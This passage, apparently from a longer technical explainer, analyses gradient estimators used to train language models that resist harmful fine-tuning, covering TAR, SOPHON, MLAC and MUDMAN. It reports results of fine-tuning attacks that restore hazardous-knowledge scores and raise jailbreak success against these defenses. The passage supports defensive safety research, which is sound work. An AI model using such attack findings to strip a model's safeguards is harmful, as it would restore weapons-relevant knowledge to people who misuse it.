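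A defender chooses starting weights, not a learning rate, so this mechanism doesn't transfer directly. But a short simulation still misleads the defender in the three-direction example, which has no noise. Consider a fourth direction with curvature 0.5, where each step multiplies an edit by 0.95. A five-step attack leaves 77% of the edit, but a 200-step attack leaves less than 0.01%. The defender would put effort into a protection that only delays the attacker, and perhaps lose some ordinary capability as a result.

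Wu and colleagues exempt few-shot learning from their warning because the model will take only a few steps in actual use. The exemption doesn't apply to tamper-resistance training, since the attacker decides how many steps to run.

Truncation can even reverse the direction of the gradient. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for a 10,000-step training run of a small network, cutting the run into windows and summing the gradients from each. The learning rate started near its optimum, but with short windows it moved away and the loss rose, because the summed gradient was anti-correlated with the true one. Gradients from early in the run pushed the learning rate up strongly, while later ones pushed it down slightly, and short windows distorted the balance between them. Windows of 1,000 steps or more gave better results.

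The identity-replaced estimate is safer in that each component keeps its correct sign if the curvature stays constant and ηc is below 1 for every curvature c, since all the factors are then positive. A factor turns negative when ηc exceeds 1, so skipping an odd number of steps flips the sign along that direction. If the curvature changes during the attack, the directions can mix, and the estimate can point the wrong way even when every factor is positive.

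A longer window also doesn't always reduce the bias. Suppose a 20-step attack spends its first ten steps on a ridge along one direction, with a factor of 1.05 per step, and its last ten in a valley, with a factor of 0.95. The exact product is 0.975. Replacing every factor with 1 gives an error of under 3%. Differentiating through only the last ten steps gives 0.599, an error of 39%, because the estimate includes the shrinking in the valley but not the growth on the ridge that offsets it.

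Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, measured the bias of truncated gradients in reinforcement learning. They learned two learning rates for a simple agent, sampled windows of various lengths from its training, and compared the truncated gradients with a precise finite-difference estimate. Bias generally fell as the windows grew, but the ranges for different lengths overlapped enough that bias may sometimes have risen.

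They give two reasons. Training dynamics are complicated, so adding more steps isn't guaranteed to bring the gradient closer to the true gradient. A shorter window also changes the objective, since it averages the agent's returns over fewer steps before differentiating. Variance, meanwhile, grew rapidly with window length. Part of the bias in their experiments arises because an agent's learning changes the data it collects, which doesn't happen when an attacker trains on a fixed dataset.

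### Exchanging bias for variance

A defender can remove truncation bias by choosing the length of the attack at random and reweighting the result. Beatson and Adams (2019), in *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, develop this idea, which goes back to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. Let G_n be the meta-gradient from an attack of n steps. Then

G_20 = G_5 + (G_10 − G_5) + (G_20 − G_10).

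The defender picks one of these three terms at random, computes only that term, and divides it by the probability of picking it. The average over many draws is exactly G_20.

Along the ridge of the example, with the original linear defense loss, the three terms are 1.276, 0.353 and 1.024. If the defender picks one of them with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, the estimate is 2.553, 1.410 or 4.098. Its average is the correct 2.653, and the attack takes 10 steps on average instead of 20. However, the estimate now has a standard deviation of 0.96, where before it had no randomness.

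An alternative called Russian roulette adds the terms in order, decides at random after each one whether to stop, and gives later terms more weight to compensate for the runs that stopped early. Beatson and Adams found that Russian roulette converged very poorly when they tuned a learning rate, while picking a single term worked well.

Their guarantees require the differences between successive gradients to shrink quickly as n grows. Along a ridge the differences grow instead, so the defender must either accept a large variance or sample long attacks so often that little computation is saved. Random lengths also reduce only the average computation. Peak memory doesn't fall, because the defender's hardware must still handle the longest attack when it is sampled. The estimate is unbiased only for that longest attack, not for an attacker who trains for more steps.

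The evidence from larger models is discouraging. On a language model with 5.9 million parameters, the method sped up early training somewhat, then reverted to the full-length gradient and progressed slightly more slowly than training that used the full-length gradient from the start. Beatson and Adams suspect that their assumptions about how the terms vary together don't suit problems with many parameters.

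*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) builds on evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by adding random noise vectors to the outer parameters and averaging those vectors, each weighted by the resulting loss. Evolution strategies have the same truncation bias as truncated backpropagation when applied to short windows. The persistent version continues each noisy copy's training run from one window to the next, adds fresh noise in every window, and multiplies each window's loss by the sum of all the noise that copy has received so far. This sum accounts for the influence of earlier windows, which removes the truncation bias and gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a slightly smoothed loss.

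Vicol and colleagues tested the persistent method on a one-parameter problem in which short windows give a gradient with the wrong sign. Backpropagation failed with windows of 1 and 10 steps and needed windows of about 100 steps to move the parameter in the right direction. When averaged over 1,000 noisy copies, the persistent method performed almost identically to the exact gradient.

That advantage depends on the outer parameters being used at every step. In a tamper-resistance defense, only noise added to the starting weights has an effect, so the method becomes ordinary evolution strategies over the complete attack.

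The number of weights is a bigger obstacle. For a linear loss with P parameters, averaging over N pairs of opposite perturbations gives an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is typically about √(N/(N + P)). With 8 billion weights and 1,000 pairs, the cosine is about 0.0004. Reaching even 0.1 would take about 80 million pairs of simulated attacks for every update to θ.

It is unclear whether any tamper-resistance defense has used either method. Zloczower and colleagues briefly describe MLAC, TAR and two one-step defenses, Booster and CTRAP, in their survey without mentioning either method. PATCHER's published algorithm uses a fixed number of attack steps.

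## First-order estimates that treat the attack as a fixed shift

At its cheapest, backward truncation differentiates through none of the attack. The defender runs all K steps, takes the gradient of the defense loss at the attacked weights, and applies it to the original weights:

ĝ = ∇L_def(θ_K).

This is the first-order estimate. It equals the truncated estimate ĝ_S with S = 0, so the identity matrix replaces the whole attack Jacobian.

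The estimate comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). Their method, MAML, searches for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task from a few examples, and the first-order version needs less computation. They wanted a model that is easy to fine-tune, but a defender wants one that is hard to fine-tune on harmful data.

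The same formula also follows from writing the attacked weights as θ_K = θ + Δ and treating the attack shift Δ as a constant. Δ actually depends on θ, because an attacker who starts from different weights computes different gradients. If the defender ignores this dependence, θ_K moves one for one with θ, and the gradient of L_def(θ + Δ) is ∇L_def(θ_K). Tamirisa and colleagues describe their use of this formula as a straight-through estimator, a method for training networks that contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The software performs the step, which here is the entire attack, normally on the forward pass and treats it as the identity on the backward pass.

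### The algorithm and what it saves

Each defense update has three parts:

1. Copy θ and run K attack steps on the copy, overwriting the old weights each time.
2. Compute ∇L_def at the final weights θ_K, on data that the attack did not use.
3. Return to θ and step against λ∇L_def(θ_K) + ∇L_keep(θ).

Tamirisa and colleagues keep the two sets of data separate because first-order meta-learning performed worse without held-out batches in Nichol and colleagues' experiments.

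First-order estimates mainly reduce memory use. For a model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, the defender stores two copies of the weights, or 32 GB, plus the attacker's optimizer state. This total does not grow with the number of attack steps, whereas full backpropagation without checkpointing needs about 1 TB of saved weights for 64 steps. The defender also doesn't have to compute Hessian-vector products, and the attack can include operations that have no derivative.

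The saving in computation is smaller, because the defender still runs the whole attack before every update. Finn and colleagues found that dropping the second derivatives sped up network computation by roughly 33% in an image-recognition task.

The first-order estimate is also one ordinary gradient, so it can't explode over a long attack as the exact gradient can.

### What the fixed shift leaves out

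Write v for ∇L_def(θ_K). Multiplying out the exact meta-gradient gives

g = v − η Σ_k H_k v + η² Σ_{j<k} H_j H_k v − …

The first-order estimate keeps only v. For a small learning rate, the largest missing term is −ηΣH_k v, which accounts for how an edit to θ changes the attacker's gradients. If no curvature exceeds β in size, the truncation bound with S = 0 becomes

‖ĝ − g‖ ≤ [(1 + ηβ)^K − 1] ‖ĝ‖.

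For small ηβ, the bracket is about ηβK, and PATCHER's error bound has a term of the same form. The bracket must be below 1 to guarantee progress, so a 64-step attack needs ηβ below about 0.011. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable up to ηβ = 2, so an attacker can use values more than 180 times that limit before the attack diverges.

In the three-direction example, the first-order estimate is (1, 1, 1) for every attack length.

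| Attack steps (K) | Exact meta-gradient | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.990, 1.050) | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 5 | (0.031, 0.951, 1.276) | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 20 | (0.000, 0.818, 2.653) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 64 | (0.000, 0.526, 22.70) | 0.96 | 0.59 |

With 20 steps, the defender puts as much effort into the first direction, where the attack erases nearly all of each edit, as into the third, where it magnifies each edit. A step of a given length achieves 72% of the available improvement.

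As the attack gets longer, the cosine approaches 1/√3, or 0.58, because the ridge, one of three directions, comes to dominate the exact gradient. With a million directions, equal components in v and a single dominant ridge, the cosine would approach 0.001. But by then the exact gradient might be accurate only over a tiny range, so a low cosine with it would matter less.

The first-order estimate does unusually badly in the example because the defense loss is linear, so evaluating its gradient at θ_K adds no information about the attack. With the curved defense loss ½(x² + y² + z²) and a start at (1, 1, 1), the estimate after 20 steps is (0, 0.818, 2.653) and the exact gradient is (0, 0.669, 7.040). The estimate has a relative error of 0.62, but its cosine similarity with the exact gradient is 0.98. The gradient at the unattacked weights has a cosine similarity of only 0.63, so most of the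 improvement in direction comes from running the attack, even without differentiating through it.

### Half of the curvature term

A single attack step shows which part of the effect survives. Suppose the defense loss is the negated attack loss on the same data, so the defender wants the attack loss to be high. Write a for the attack gradient at θ and H for the Hessian there. The step moves the weights to θ − ηa, where the attack gradient is approximately a − ηHa. Ignoring terms in η², the two gradients are

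first-order: −(a − ηHa)

exact: −(I − ηH)(a − ηHa) ≈ −(a − 2ηHa).

The first-order estimate keeps half of the curvature term.

One attack step lowers the attack loss by about η‖a‖², and the gradient of ‖a‖² is 2Ha. A defender following the exact gradient therefore raises the attack loss before the step and also shrinks the attack gradient, so that the step lowers the loss by less. A defender using the first-order estimate does both, but gives the second effect only half its proper weight.

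The missing half comes from the length of the step. If the attacker always moved a fixed distance ε in the direction −a, the attack loss would fall by about ε‖a‖, and the exact and first-order gradients would both be −(a − εHa/‖a‖), ignoring terms in ε². But plain gradient descent moves a distance η‖a‖, which depends on θ. The first-order gradient treats the shift as fixed, so it omits the defender's benefit from making the step shorter.

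This makes the estimate more accurate at the start of an Adam attack, because a tiny edit to θ hardly changes Adam's first step, but curvature matters again in later steps.

A similar justification for a fixed shift exists in conventional adversarial training, where the attacker finds the worst perturbation within a bounded set. By Danskin's theorem, if that perturbation is unique, the defender can hold it constant and still get the exact gradient. A fine-tuning attacker doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it stops after K steps and usually lowers its own loss instead of maximizing the defender's.

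For K steps on the same data, the exact gradient is about −(a − 2KηHa) and the first-order estimate is −(a − KηHa), so the estimate keeps half of the Ha term. Nichol and colleagues derived this ratio for few-shot learning, where each step uses a different batch from one task and the two halves of the term are equal on average. They note that the expansion holds only when ηK is small. Reptile, their own first-order method, uses the attack shift itself as the gradient. By the same expansion, it keeps slightly less than a quarter of the term, and it cannot include a separate defense loss.

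Most defenses do use a separate loss, and then the surviving share need not be half. Write d for the gradient of the defense loss at θ and D for its Hessian. After one attack step, the defense loss is about L_def(θ) − η(a · d), so the defender benefits from making a and d point the same way. The attacker's step would then lower the defense loss too. The two gradients are

first-order: d − ηDa

exact: d − ηDa − ηHd.

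If the defense loss is linear, D is zero and the estimate has no curvature term. If the attack loss is linear, H is zero and the estimate is exact. When neither is linear, the estimate accounts for how the defense loss changes along the attacker's step, but not for how the defender could change that step.

### When the estimate points the wrong way

Under stronger curvature, the estimate can have the wrong sign. For example, with one weight θ, an attack loss of ½λθ², and a learning rate η such that ηλ = 1.5, one step moves the weight from θ to −0.5θ. The step overshoots the minimum but leaves the weight closer to it.

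The attack loss after the step is ½λ(0.5θ)², and its derivative with respect to the starting weight θ is 0.25λθ. The first-order estimate is the slope of the loss at the attacked weight, −0.5θ, which is −0.5λθ. The cosine similarity between the two is −1, and the relative error of the estimate is 3. A defender trying to raise the post-attack loss should move θ away from zero, but following the estimate moves θ toward zero, which helps the attacker.

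The same reversal happens after any odd number of steps. For a single step in any number of dimensions, ĝ · g is at least (1 − ηβ)‖v‖², so a reversal requires ηβ > 1.

Two attack steps can make the first-order estimate v point against the exact gradient, even if neither step overshoots. Suppose v has length 1 and the first step erases all of an edit except its component along a line 60° to one side of v. The second step does the same with a line 60° to the other side. The exact gradient comes from applying these projections to v in reverse order. Projecting v onto the second step's line leaves a vector of length 0.5, at 120° to the first step's line. Projecting that vector onto the first line halves its length again and leaves it pointing backward along the line. The exact gradient therefore has length 0.25 and a cosine of −0.5 with v. In both steps, ηc is either 0 or 1 for every curvature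 c, so neither step is unstable. The reversal happens because different directions survive each step, which could occur when the attacker changes batches.

### Where training settles

A wrong gradient would matter less if training still reached the right solution. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2019), in *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, studied this question for MAML. For a collection of tasks with losses f_i, they minimized the average of f_i(θ − η∇f_i(θ)), the loss on each task after one training step.

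Their theorem for the first-order version makes these assumptions:

- The inner loop is one gradient step, with η at most 1/(10β), and both levels use the same task loss.
- Each task loss is twice differentiable, no curvature exceeds β in size, and the Hessian changes at a limited rate.
- The average post-step loss is bounded below.
- The tasks' gradients differ from their average by at most σ, in the root-mean-square sense, and the noise from sampling data has bounded variance.

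The outer step size must also adapt to the size of the task gradients. With large enough batches, first-order MAML then reaches a point where the true meta-gradient has length of order ησβ. Exact MAML can reduce this length to any ε > 0 in O(1/ε²) updates. The first-order version's error floor is small when the inner learning rate is low or the tasks are similar.

The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that first-order training must stop short. Fallah and colleagues show that it can by solving the case of quadratic losses, where exact and first-order MAML converge to different points. Suppose there are two tasks in one dimension, with curvatures 1 and 5, minima at 0 and 1, and η = 0.1. Minimizing the average loss without an inner step gives θ = 0.833. Exact MAML gives 0.607, which is closer to the flatter task's minimum because the inner step removes much of the steeper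 task's loss. First-order MAML gives 0.735, less than half of the way from 0.833 to 0.607.

On a small matrix-factorization problem with 20 tasks and exact gradients, the first-order method leveled off at a higher error than MAML. With noisy gradients and similar tasks, the methods performed about equally.

A tamper-resistance defense violates several of these assumptions. The attack has many steps, the two levels use different losses, and a defense loss such as negated cross-entropy has no lower bound. But a similar floor appears even against a single attack, because the capability term plays the part of a second task. Training with the first-order estimate settles where λĝ + ∇L_keep = 0. At that point, the true gradient of the defender's objective is λ(g − ĝ), and the earlier bound limits its length:

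‖λ(g − ĝ)‖ ≤ [(1 + ηβ)^K − 1] ‖∇L_keep(θ)‖.

For a 64-step attack, the bracketed term is 0.07 if ηβ is 0.001 and 0.89 if ηβ is 0.01. The bias does little harm where resistance and ordinary capability hardly conflict, because ∇L_keep is then small. It can do more harm where the defender has to give up a lot of one to get the other.

### Why success in few-shot learning transfers poorly

The best-known evidence for the first-order estimate is a comparison by Finn and colleagues on MiniImagenet, where a model must learn to distinguish five new classes of image.

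| Training method | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 28.86% | 49.79% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% | 63.15% |
| Exact MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |

The differences between the two versions of MAML are well within the margins of error. Finn and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from taking the gradient after the inner training, and little from differentiating through it.

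In few-shot learning, the inner and outer levels both lower losses on the same task, so the leading term a already moves θ toward weights that do well across tasks, and the inner training continues from there. An update with the wrong curvature term still helps. When a defender negates the attack loss, the leading term is −a, which raises the attack loss at the start, and the attacker's steps directly counteract that increase. The curvature term matters more here because it makes those steps less effective, but the estimate includes only half of it. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that their goal differs from standard meta-learning, since they want a starting point far from the attacker's optimum, but they still use the first-order approximation.

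Successful inner training also affects the error differently in few-shot learning and tamper-resistance training. The error is a matrix multiplied by v, the outer gradient after inner training. When few-shot training goes well, the outer loss falls, and v and the error usually shrink. When a simulated attack goes well, the defense loss is high and v is usually large. The absolute error is therefore likely to be largest when the defense is doing worst, and it shifts the balance between the defense and capability terms.

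Finn and colleagues suggest that the approximation works partly because networks are locally almost linear when built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Second derivatives would then often be close to zero. This explanation is only partial, since a network can be linear in its inputs without being linear in its weights. The weights of successive layers multiply one another, which produces curvature between layers, and the cross-entropy loss adds more.

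If the attack loss were exactly linear around θ, the attack shift would be the same from every nearby start, and the first-order estimate would be exact. But the defender could not slow the attack and could only choose a start from which the same shift does less harm. To make fine-tuning stall, the defender has to change the attacker's gradients, which requires the curvature that the estimate partly ignores. First-order training is therefore better suited to finding weights that tolerate a given shift than weights that prevent it.

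Zhang, Mountain and colleagues (2026), also working on few-shot learning, find in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation* that first-order and truncated estimates can have large errors. In their experiments, the error of truncated backpropagation fell slowly as they differentiated through the first few steps. Their analysis indicates that an accurate gradient requires differentiating through nearly all the steps.

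Their alternative keeps every term in the expansion of g that contains at most L Hessians. With L = 1, the estimate is v − ηΣH_k v, and the defender can compute the K Hessian-vector products in parallel because none depends on another. But the defender must again store the weights from every attack step, which loses much of the memory saving.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the method by noting that the omitted terms shrink quickly when the learning rate is small enough. In the three-direction example, the learning rate is too large for this, and adding some curvature information gives a worse estimate than adding none. For the 20-step attack, the L = 1 estimate is (−9, 0.8, 2), with a cosine of 0.23, compared with 0.72 for the plain first-order estimate. The correction reduces the combined relative error in the second and third directions from 0.60 to 0.24. But in the steep first direction,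 where ηcK is 10, the single correction term badly overshoots the true value of nearly zero.

It is unclear whether anyone has measured the gap between the first-order and full gradients on a language model under a harmful fine-tuning attack. A defender could do so with a model small enough for full backpropagation, by computing both gradients and recording their cosine similarity. The defender would need to repeat this at several points during defense training, because a defense that stalls the attack also changes the curvature along the attack's path.

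## How TAR trains language models with first-order gradients

TAR applies the first-order estimate to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model. Tamirisa and colleagues wanted the model to lack hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity even after an attacker fine-tunes it on such material. They trained it in two stages. The first stage is an initial safeguard called Random Mapping, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text toward random vectors. This hides most of the measured knowledge, but fine-tuning brings much of it back. The second stage is adversarial training, which updates θ 750 times and simulates a 64-step attack before each update.

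### Sixteen gradients from one attack

For each update, the defender draws an attacker from a small set. The biosecurity set has six attackers, which all use AdamW, a variant of Adam, but differ in training data or learning rate. The chosen attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. About every fourth step, the defender computes the gradient of the defense loss at the copy's current weights and adds it to a running sum. After the attack, the defender returns to θ and applies the averaged sum together with the gradient of the capability term. With 16 stopping points, the estimate is

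ĝ = (1/16) [∇L_def(θ_4) + ∇L_def(θ_8) + ⋯ + ∇L_def(θ_64)].

Each term is the first-order estimate for an attack that ends at that point. The exact gradient would also multiply the term at θ_k by the Jacobian of the first k attack steps. Tamirisa and colleagues describe their code, *tamper-resistance* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), as a first-order meta-learning implementation.

An attacker who stops after four steps has the weights θ_4, so a single 64-step run contains 16 attacks, one ending every four steps from 4 to 64. Running them separately would take 544 steps. The attacks from one run are correlated because they share their data, learning rate and early steps, so averaging their gradients removes less noise than averaging the gradients of 16 independent attacks would. Tamirisa and colleagues use the same held-out batch at every stopping point to reduce variance, but any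 peculiarity of that batch then affects all 16 gradients.

Including shorter attacks reduces the estimator error, because their gradient estimates omit fewer Jacobian factors. In the three-direction example with a 64-step attack, averaging the defense loss over steps 4, 8, …, 64 raises the estimate's cosine from 0.59 to 0.63 and lowers its relative error from 0.96 to 0.88. However, the average simulated attack lasts only 34 steps, which widens the mismatch with an attacker who trains for hundreds of steps.

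TAR computes the gradient of each of the 16 losses immediately, then discards the intermediate values from that forward pass. Averaging the losses and backpropagating once, as programmers usually do with a small model, would keep the values from all 16 passes in memory. The running sum of the gradients adds one number per weight, or 16 GB at 2 bytes each, spread over eight 80 GB GPUs. TAR also moves the defender's optimizer state off the GPUs while the attack runs.

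### What adversarial training adds

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge that serves as a proxy for the ability to build weapons. Random guessing would score 25%. They measured ordinary capability on unrelated subjects from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. For biosecurity, they ran 26 attacks of 500 steps each, varying the data, optimizer, learning rate and batch size, and repeated each attack with three random seeds.

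| Training | Ordinary accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Both (TAR) | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Adversarial training lowered the average post-attack accuracy from 61.6% to 35.2%. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by 5 points, on top of the 7.6 points lost to the initial safeguard. Reducing λ, the weight on the defense loss, from 4 to 1 recovered most of the loss in ordinary accuracy, bringing it to 62.5%, but raised post-attack accuracy to 39.9%.

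Without the initial safeguard, the model scored lower after the attacks than before them, probably because the attacks damaged the model in general. Tamirisa and colleagues note that where TAR keeps hazardous accuracy low after an attack, ordinary accuracy is also low. The attacker still ends up with a poor model, but the low WMDP score doesn't show that TAR blocked access to the hazardous knowledge alone. Harmless fine-tuning can still work. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%.

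No experiment compared the first-order estimate with the exact gradient, so the table shows that training against simulated attacks helped, but not how much omitting the Jacobian reduced resistance.

In an earlier version of TAR, no simulated attacker trained on ordinary data before switching to biosecurity text. Test attacks that combined the two kinds of data raised WMDP accuracy to 58.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks was 44.9%. Adding a simulated attacker that made this switch lowered those figures to 29.7% and 35.2%. The estimator didn't change, so the average improvement of nearly 10 points came from reducing the mismatch between simulated and test attacks. Some mismatch remained, since TAR's resistance varied against attackers who trained low-rank adapters or used some unfamiliar learning rates.

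The same estimator did less well at protecting refusals, where the defense loss trains the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack. Averaged over five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR and 72.5% against the original model. TAR's score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. This version had only 100 updates and a much smaller λ, and either difference could have contributed to the weaker result.

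The developers ran all of these tests themselves. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark from a separate project, found that current alignment-stage defenses largely failed under systematic stress testing.

### Simulated length and data order

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the effect of the simulated attack's length, K, by training models with K set to 8, 16, 32 and 64, then attacking each for 1,000 steps on held-out biosecurity text. The attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for a while with every model, and the plateau was higher and lasted longer as K increased.

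Resistance improved as simulated attacks were lengthened up to 64 steps, even though the first-order estimate usually gets less accurate over longer attacks. Within that range, the benefit of a longer attack outweighed any added estimator error. Part of the benefit may have come from extra computation, since a longer attack takes more steps and supplies more gradients for each update if their spacing stays the same.

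The plateau can also last much longer than the simulated attack. In one 1,000-step test, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped falling after about 200 steps. On a model protected by LLMU, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate attacks, the same attack took under 20 steps to reach the loss range where hazardous knowledge returns. The attack on the TAR model stalled even though the first-order estimate had seemed poorly suited to producing that effect. It is unclear what property of the weights caused the stall.

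The first release of TAR overstated how reliably the method resisted fine-tuning attacks. A fault in the data-loading software had overridden the random seeds, so every data order in the test attacks had also occurred in the attacks simulated during training. After outside researchers reported that TAR's robustness depended on data order, Tamirisa and colleagues found and corrected the fault. They then repeated a 1,000-step attack five times with different data orders. The runs gave similar results for about 500 steps, then increasingly different ones.

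Tamirisa and colleagues also found that their ordinary instruction data contained hazardous material, which had left the first model vulnerable to certain prompts. In October 2024, they released a biosecurity model retrained on clean data. The accuracies above come from the corrected experiments.

Data order is therefore another form of attack mismatch, which a more accurate gradient wouldn't remove.

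### Why negated cross-entropy failed

TAR's defense loss for hazardous knowledge is negative entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over possible next tokens. For Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, entropy is highest, at 11.76, when every token is equally likely. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried the more obvious choice, the attacker's cross-entropy with its sign reversed. They capped it because maximizing cross-entropy without a limit can make training diverge.

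With negated cross-entropy as the defender's loss, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low afterwards. With entropy instead, the defender eventually kept the attacker's loss high through all 64 steps.

One explanation is that negated cross-entropy is a poor objective. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang et al., 2024), which presents a defense for image models, derives part of the reason. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the correct answer. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is p − 1. Its magnitude grows as p falls, so the gradients get larger as the defender succeeds in lowering p. In the paper's experiments, maximizing cross-entropy sometimes produced abrupt jumps in the loss or NaN values. *SOPHON* replaces cross-entropy with two losses whose gradients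 shrink to zero as the defender reaches its goal, and reports no instability in over 200 uses.

The formula may also explain the low loss at later steps. The cross-entropy gradient has size 0.01 at a point on the path where the attacker has restored p to 0.99, but is close to 1 at an earlier point where p is near zero. The average over the path therefore depends mostly on points where the defence is already working, until the loss at those points reaches the cap and its gradient vanishes. Entropy balances the points better. With only two possible answers, its gradient has size 0.045 at p = 0.99 and zero when the answers are equally likely.

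The other explanation is that the first-order estimate leaves out the attacker's correction. This is an inference, because Tamirisa and colleagues didn't test it. In the steep direction of the three-direction example, only a sixteenth of the defender's edit remains after four steps. The first-order estimate at that point is calculated as if the whole edit remained, so it overstates the edit's benefit by a factor of 16. A defender following the estimate keeps pushing in that direction. The attack loss then starts very high and is low a few steps later, which is the pattern Tamirisa and colleagues saw.

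The evidence for the first explanation is more direct, because changing the defense loss while keeping the same estimator changed the result. This shows that the choice of loss mattered, but the estimator could also have contributed, since negated cross-entropy might need a more accurate gradient than entropy does.

MLAC gives some support to the second explanation, since Henderson and colleagues trained it successfully with negated cross-entropy and unrolled gradients. But MLAC protected only a tiny text classifier and differed from TAR in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gradient. A better test would be to train a small language model four times, using each loss with the first-order gradient and again with the exact one. If negated cross-entropy failed only with the first-order gradient, the missing Jacobian would be the cause.

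### SOPHON and the adapted baselines

In the SOPHON paper, Deng and colleagues note that the gradient of their objective contains second-order terms, and say they use the first-order approximation from MAML to save computation. They acknowledge that this may be less accurate. They don't name an estimator in their instructions for running the code, though one of the commands sets a batch count of 50.

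SOPHON simulates 50 steps of Adam and sums the defense loss after every step, much as TAR averages over points on its path. The simulated attackers use learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and several batch sizes. SOPHON alternates between updates that make the model resist these attackers and updates that preserve its ordinary performance.

In the main experiment, Deng and colleagues protected an image classifier against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, or 5,000 steps, the protected model reached 15.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the unprotected model and 62.7% for one trained from scratch. Accuracy on the original task fell only from 99.6% to 96.2%.

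That test used gradient descent with momentum. When the attacker switched to Adam and continued for 50 epochs, the protected model reached 75.6%, and with Adadelta, another optimizer that adapts its step sizes, it reached 78.8%. Both results are better than training from scratch, though the attacker needed about ten times as many epochs. SOPHON had simulated Adam during training, so an unfamiliar optimizer can't explain the recovery under Adam. Gradient error could explain it, as could the length of the attack, which was hundreds of times longer than the simulated one.

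Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both earlier defenses to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, calling them MLAC-AR and SOPHON-AR. The biosecurity results were:

| Defense | Ordinary accuracy | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAC-AR | 49.1% | 31.2% | 50.6% |
| SOPHON-AR | 27.2% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

SOPHON-AR has the lowest accuracy after attacks, but its ordinary accuracy is barely above guessing, so the model is useless. Tamirisa and colleagues couldn't fix this despite extensive tuning. MLAC-AR diverged until they capped its cross-entropy at 11.76. With the cap, it held post-attack accuracy to 33.6% in chemistry, but attackers recovered much more accuracy in biosecurity.

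We can learn little about exact gradients from these results. Tamirisa and colleagues describe how they changed MLAC's loss but not whether they kept its unrolled gradient, which would have required a lot of computing resources for a model of this size. If MLAC-AR used the first-order estimate, its weak results could be due to the loss, the estimator or both.

### What meta-learning adds in MUDMAN

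*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the parts of such a defense separately. The method periodically copies the model to create an adversary, then trains both in a single loop. In each round, the adversary takes one step on the data to be forgotten. The defender computes an unlearning gradient at the adversary's weights and applies it to the original model.

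This is also a first-order estimate, but it has an extra source of error because the original model keeps changing between copies. The adversary's weights come from an attack on an older version of θ, so they can differ from those the same attack would reach from the current θ. MUDMAN also uses the same batch to train the adversary and compute the unlearning gradient, although Nichol and colleagues say first-order MAML needs separate data for the two.

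Before applying the unlearning gradient, MUDMAN rescales it to a fixed length. It then compares this gradient with the one that preserves ordinary performance and sets the unlearning gradient to zero for every weight where the two have opposite signs, a step Sondej and colleagues call disruption masking.

They removed one component at a time and searched again for the best training settings, running hundreds of trials for each version. They used three language models, with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion parameters, and tried to remove either Python coding or knowledge of molecular biology. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model to see how much of the removed ability or knowledge it regained.

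In the MUDMAN experiments, meta-learning, meaning the use of an adversary, tended to help, but not in every combination of model and data. The benefit was clearer when measured by the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on WMDP biology questions. Meta-learning didn't help at all when the goal was to remove cruel tendencies instead of knowledge. Masking accounted for most of MUDMAN's advantage over TAR, but that comparison used an adapted version of TAR with a single training loop and no initial safeguard, so it doesn't show whether MUDMAN outperforms the full method.

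Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that the adversary helps because ordinary unlearning may switch off the parts of the network that hold the unwanted knowledge without erasing them. Backpropagation can't locate inactive parts, so unlearning would stop there. Training an adversary would switch them back on, and the defender could then continue to erase them. If this is right, much of the first-order estimate's value comes from computing the gradient at attacked weights, which doesn't require the attack Jacobian.

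One of their unsuccessful variants fits this account. They computed the gradient that locates the unwanted parts only once, using the original model, and reused it throughout. This worked about as well as meta-learning at first, but the gradient later became outdated.

Sondej and colleagues also tried to make relearning harder by directly shrinking the gradients an attacker would use, which is part of what the missing curvature terms would do. These attempts did worse than simpler methods. They regard this as consistent with Finn and colleagues' finding that second derivatives added little in few-shot learning. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Sondej and colleagues edited weights or activations by hand-designed rules and didn't calculate the exact meta-gradient. Their 14-million-parameter model was small enough for full backpropagation through a short attack, but they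 reported no comparisons that included it.

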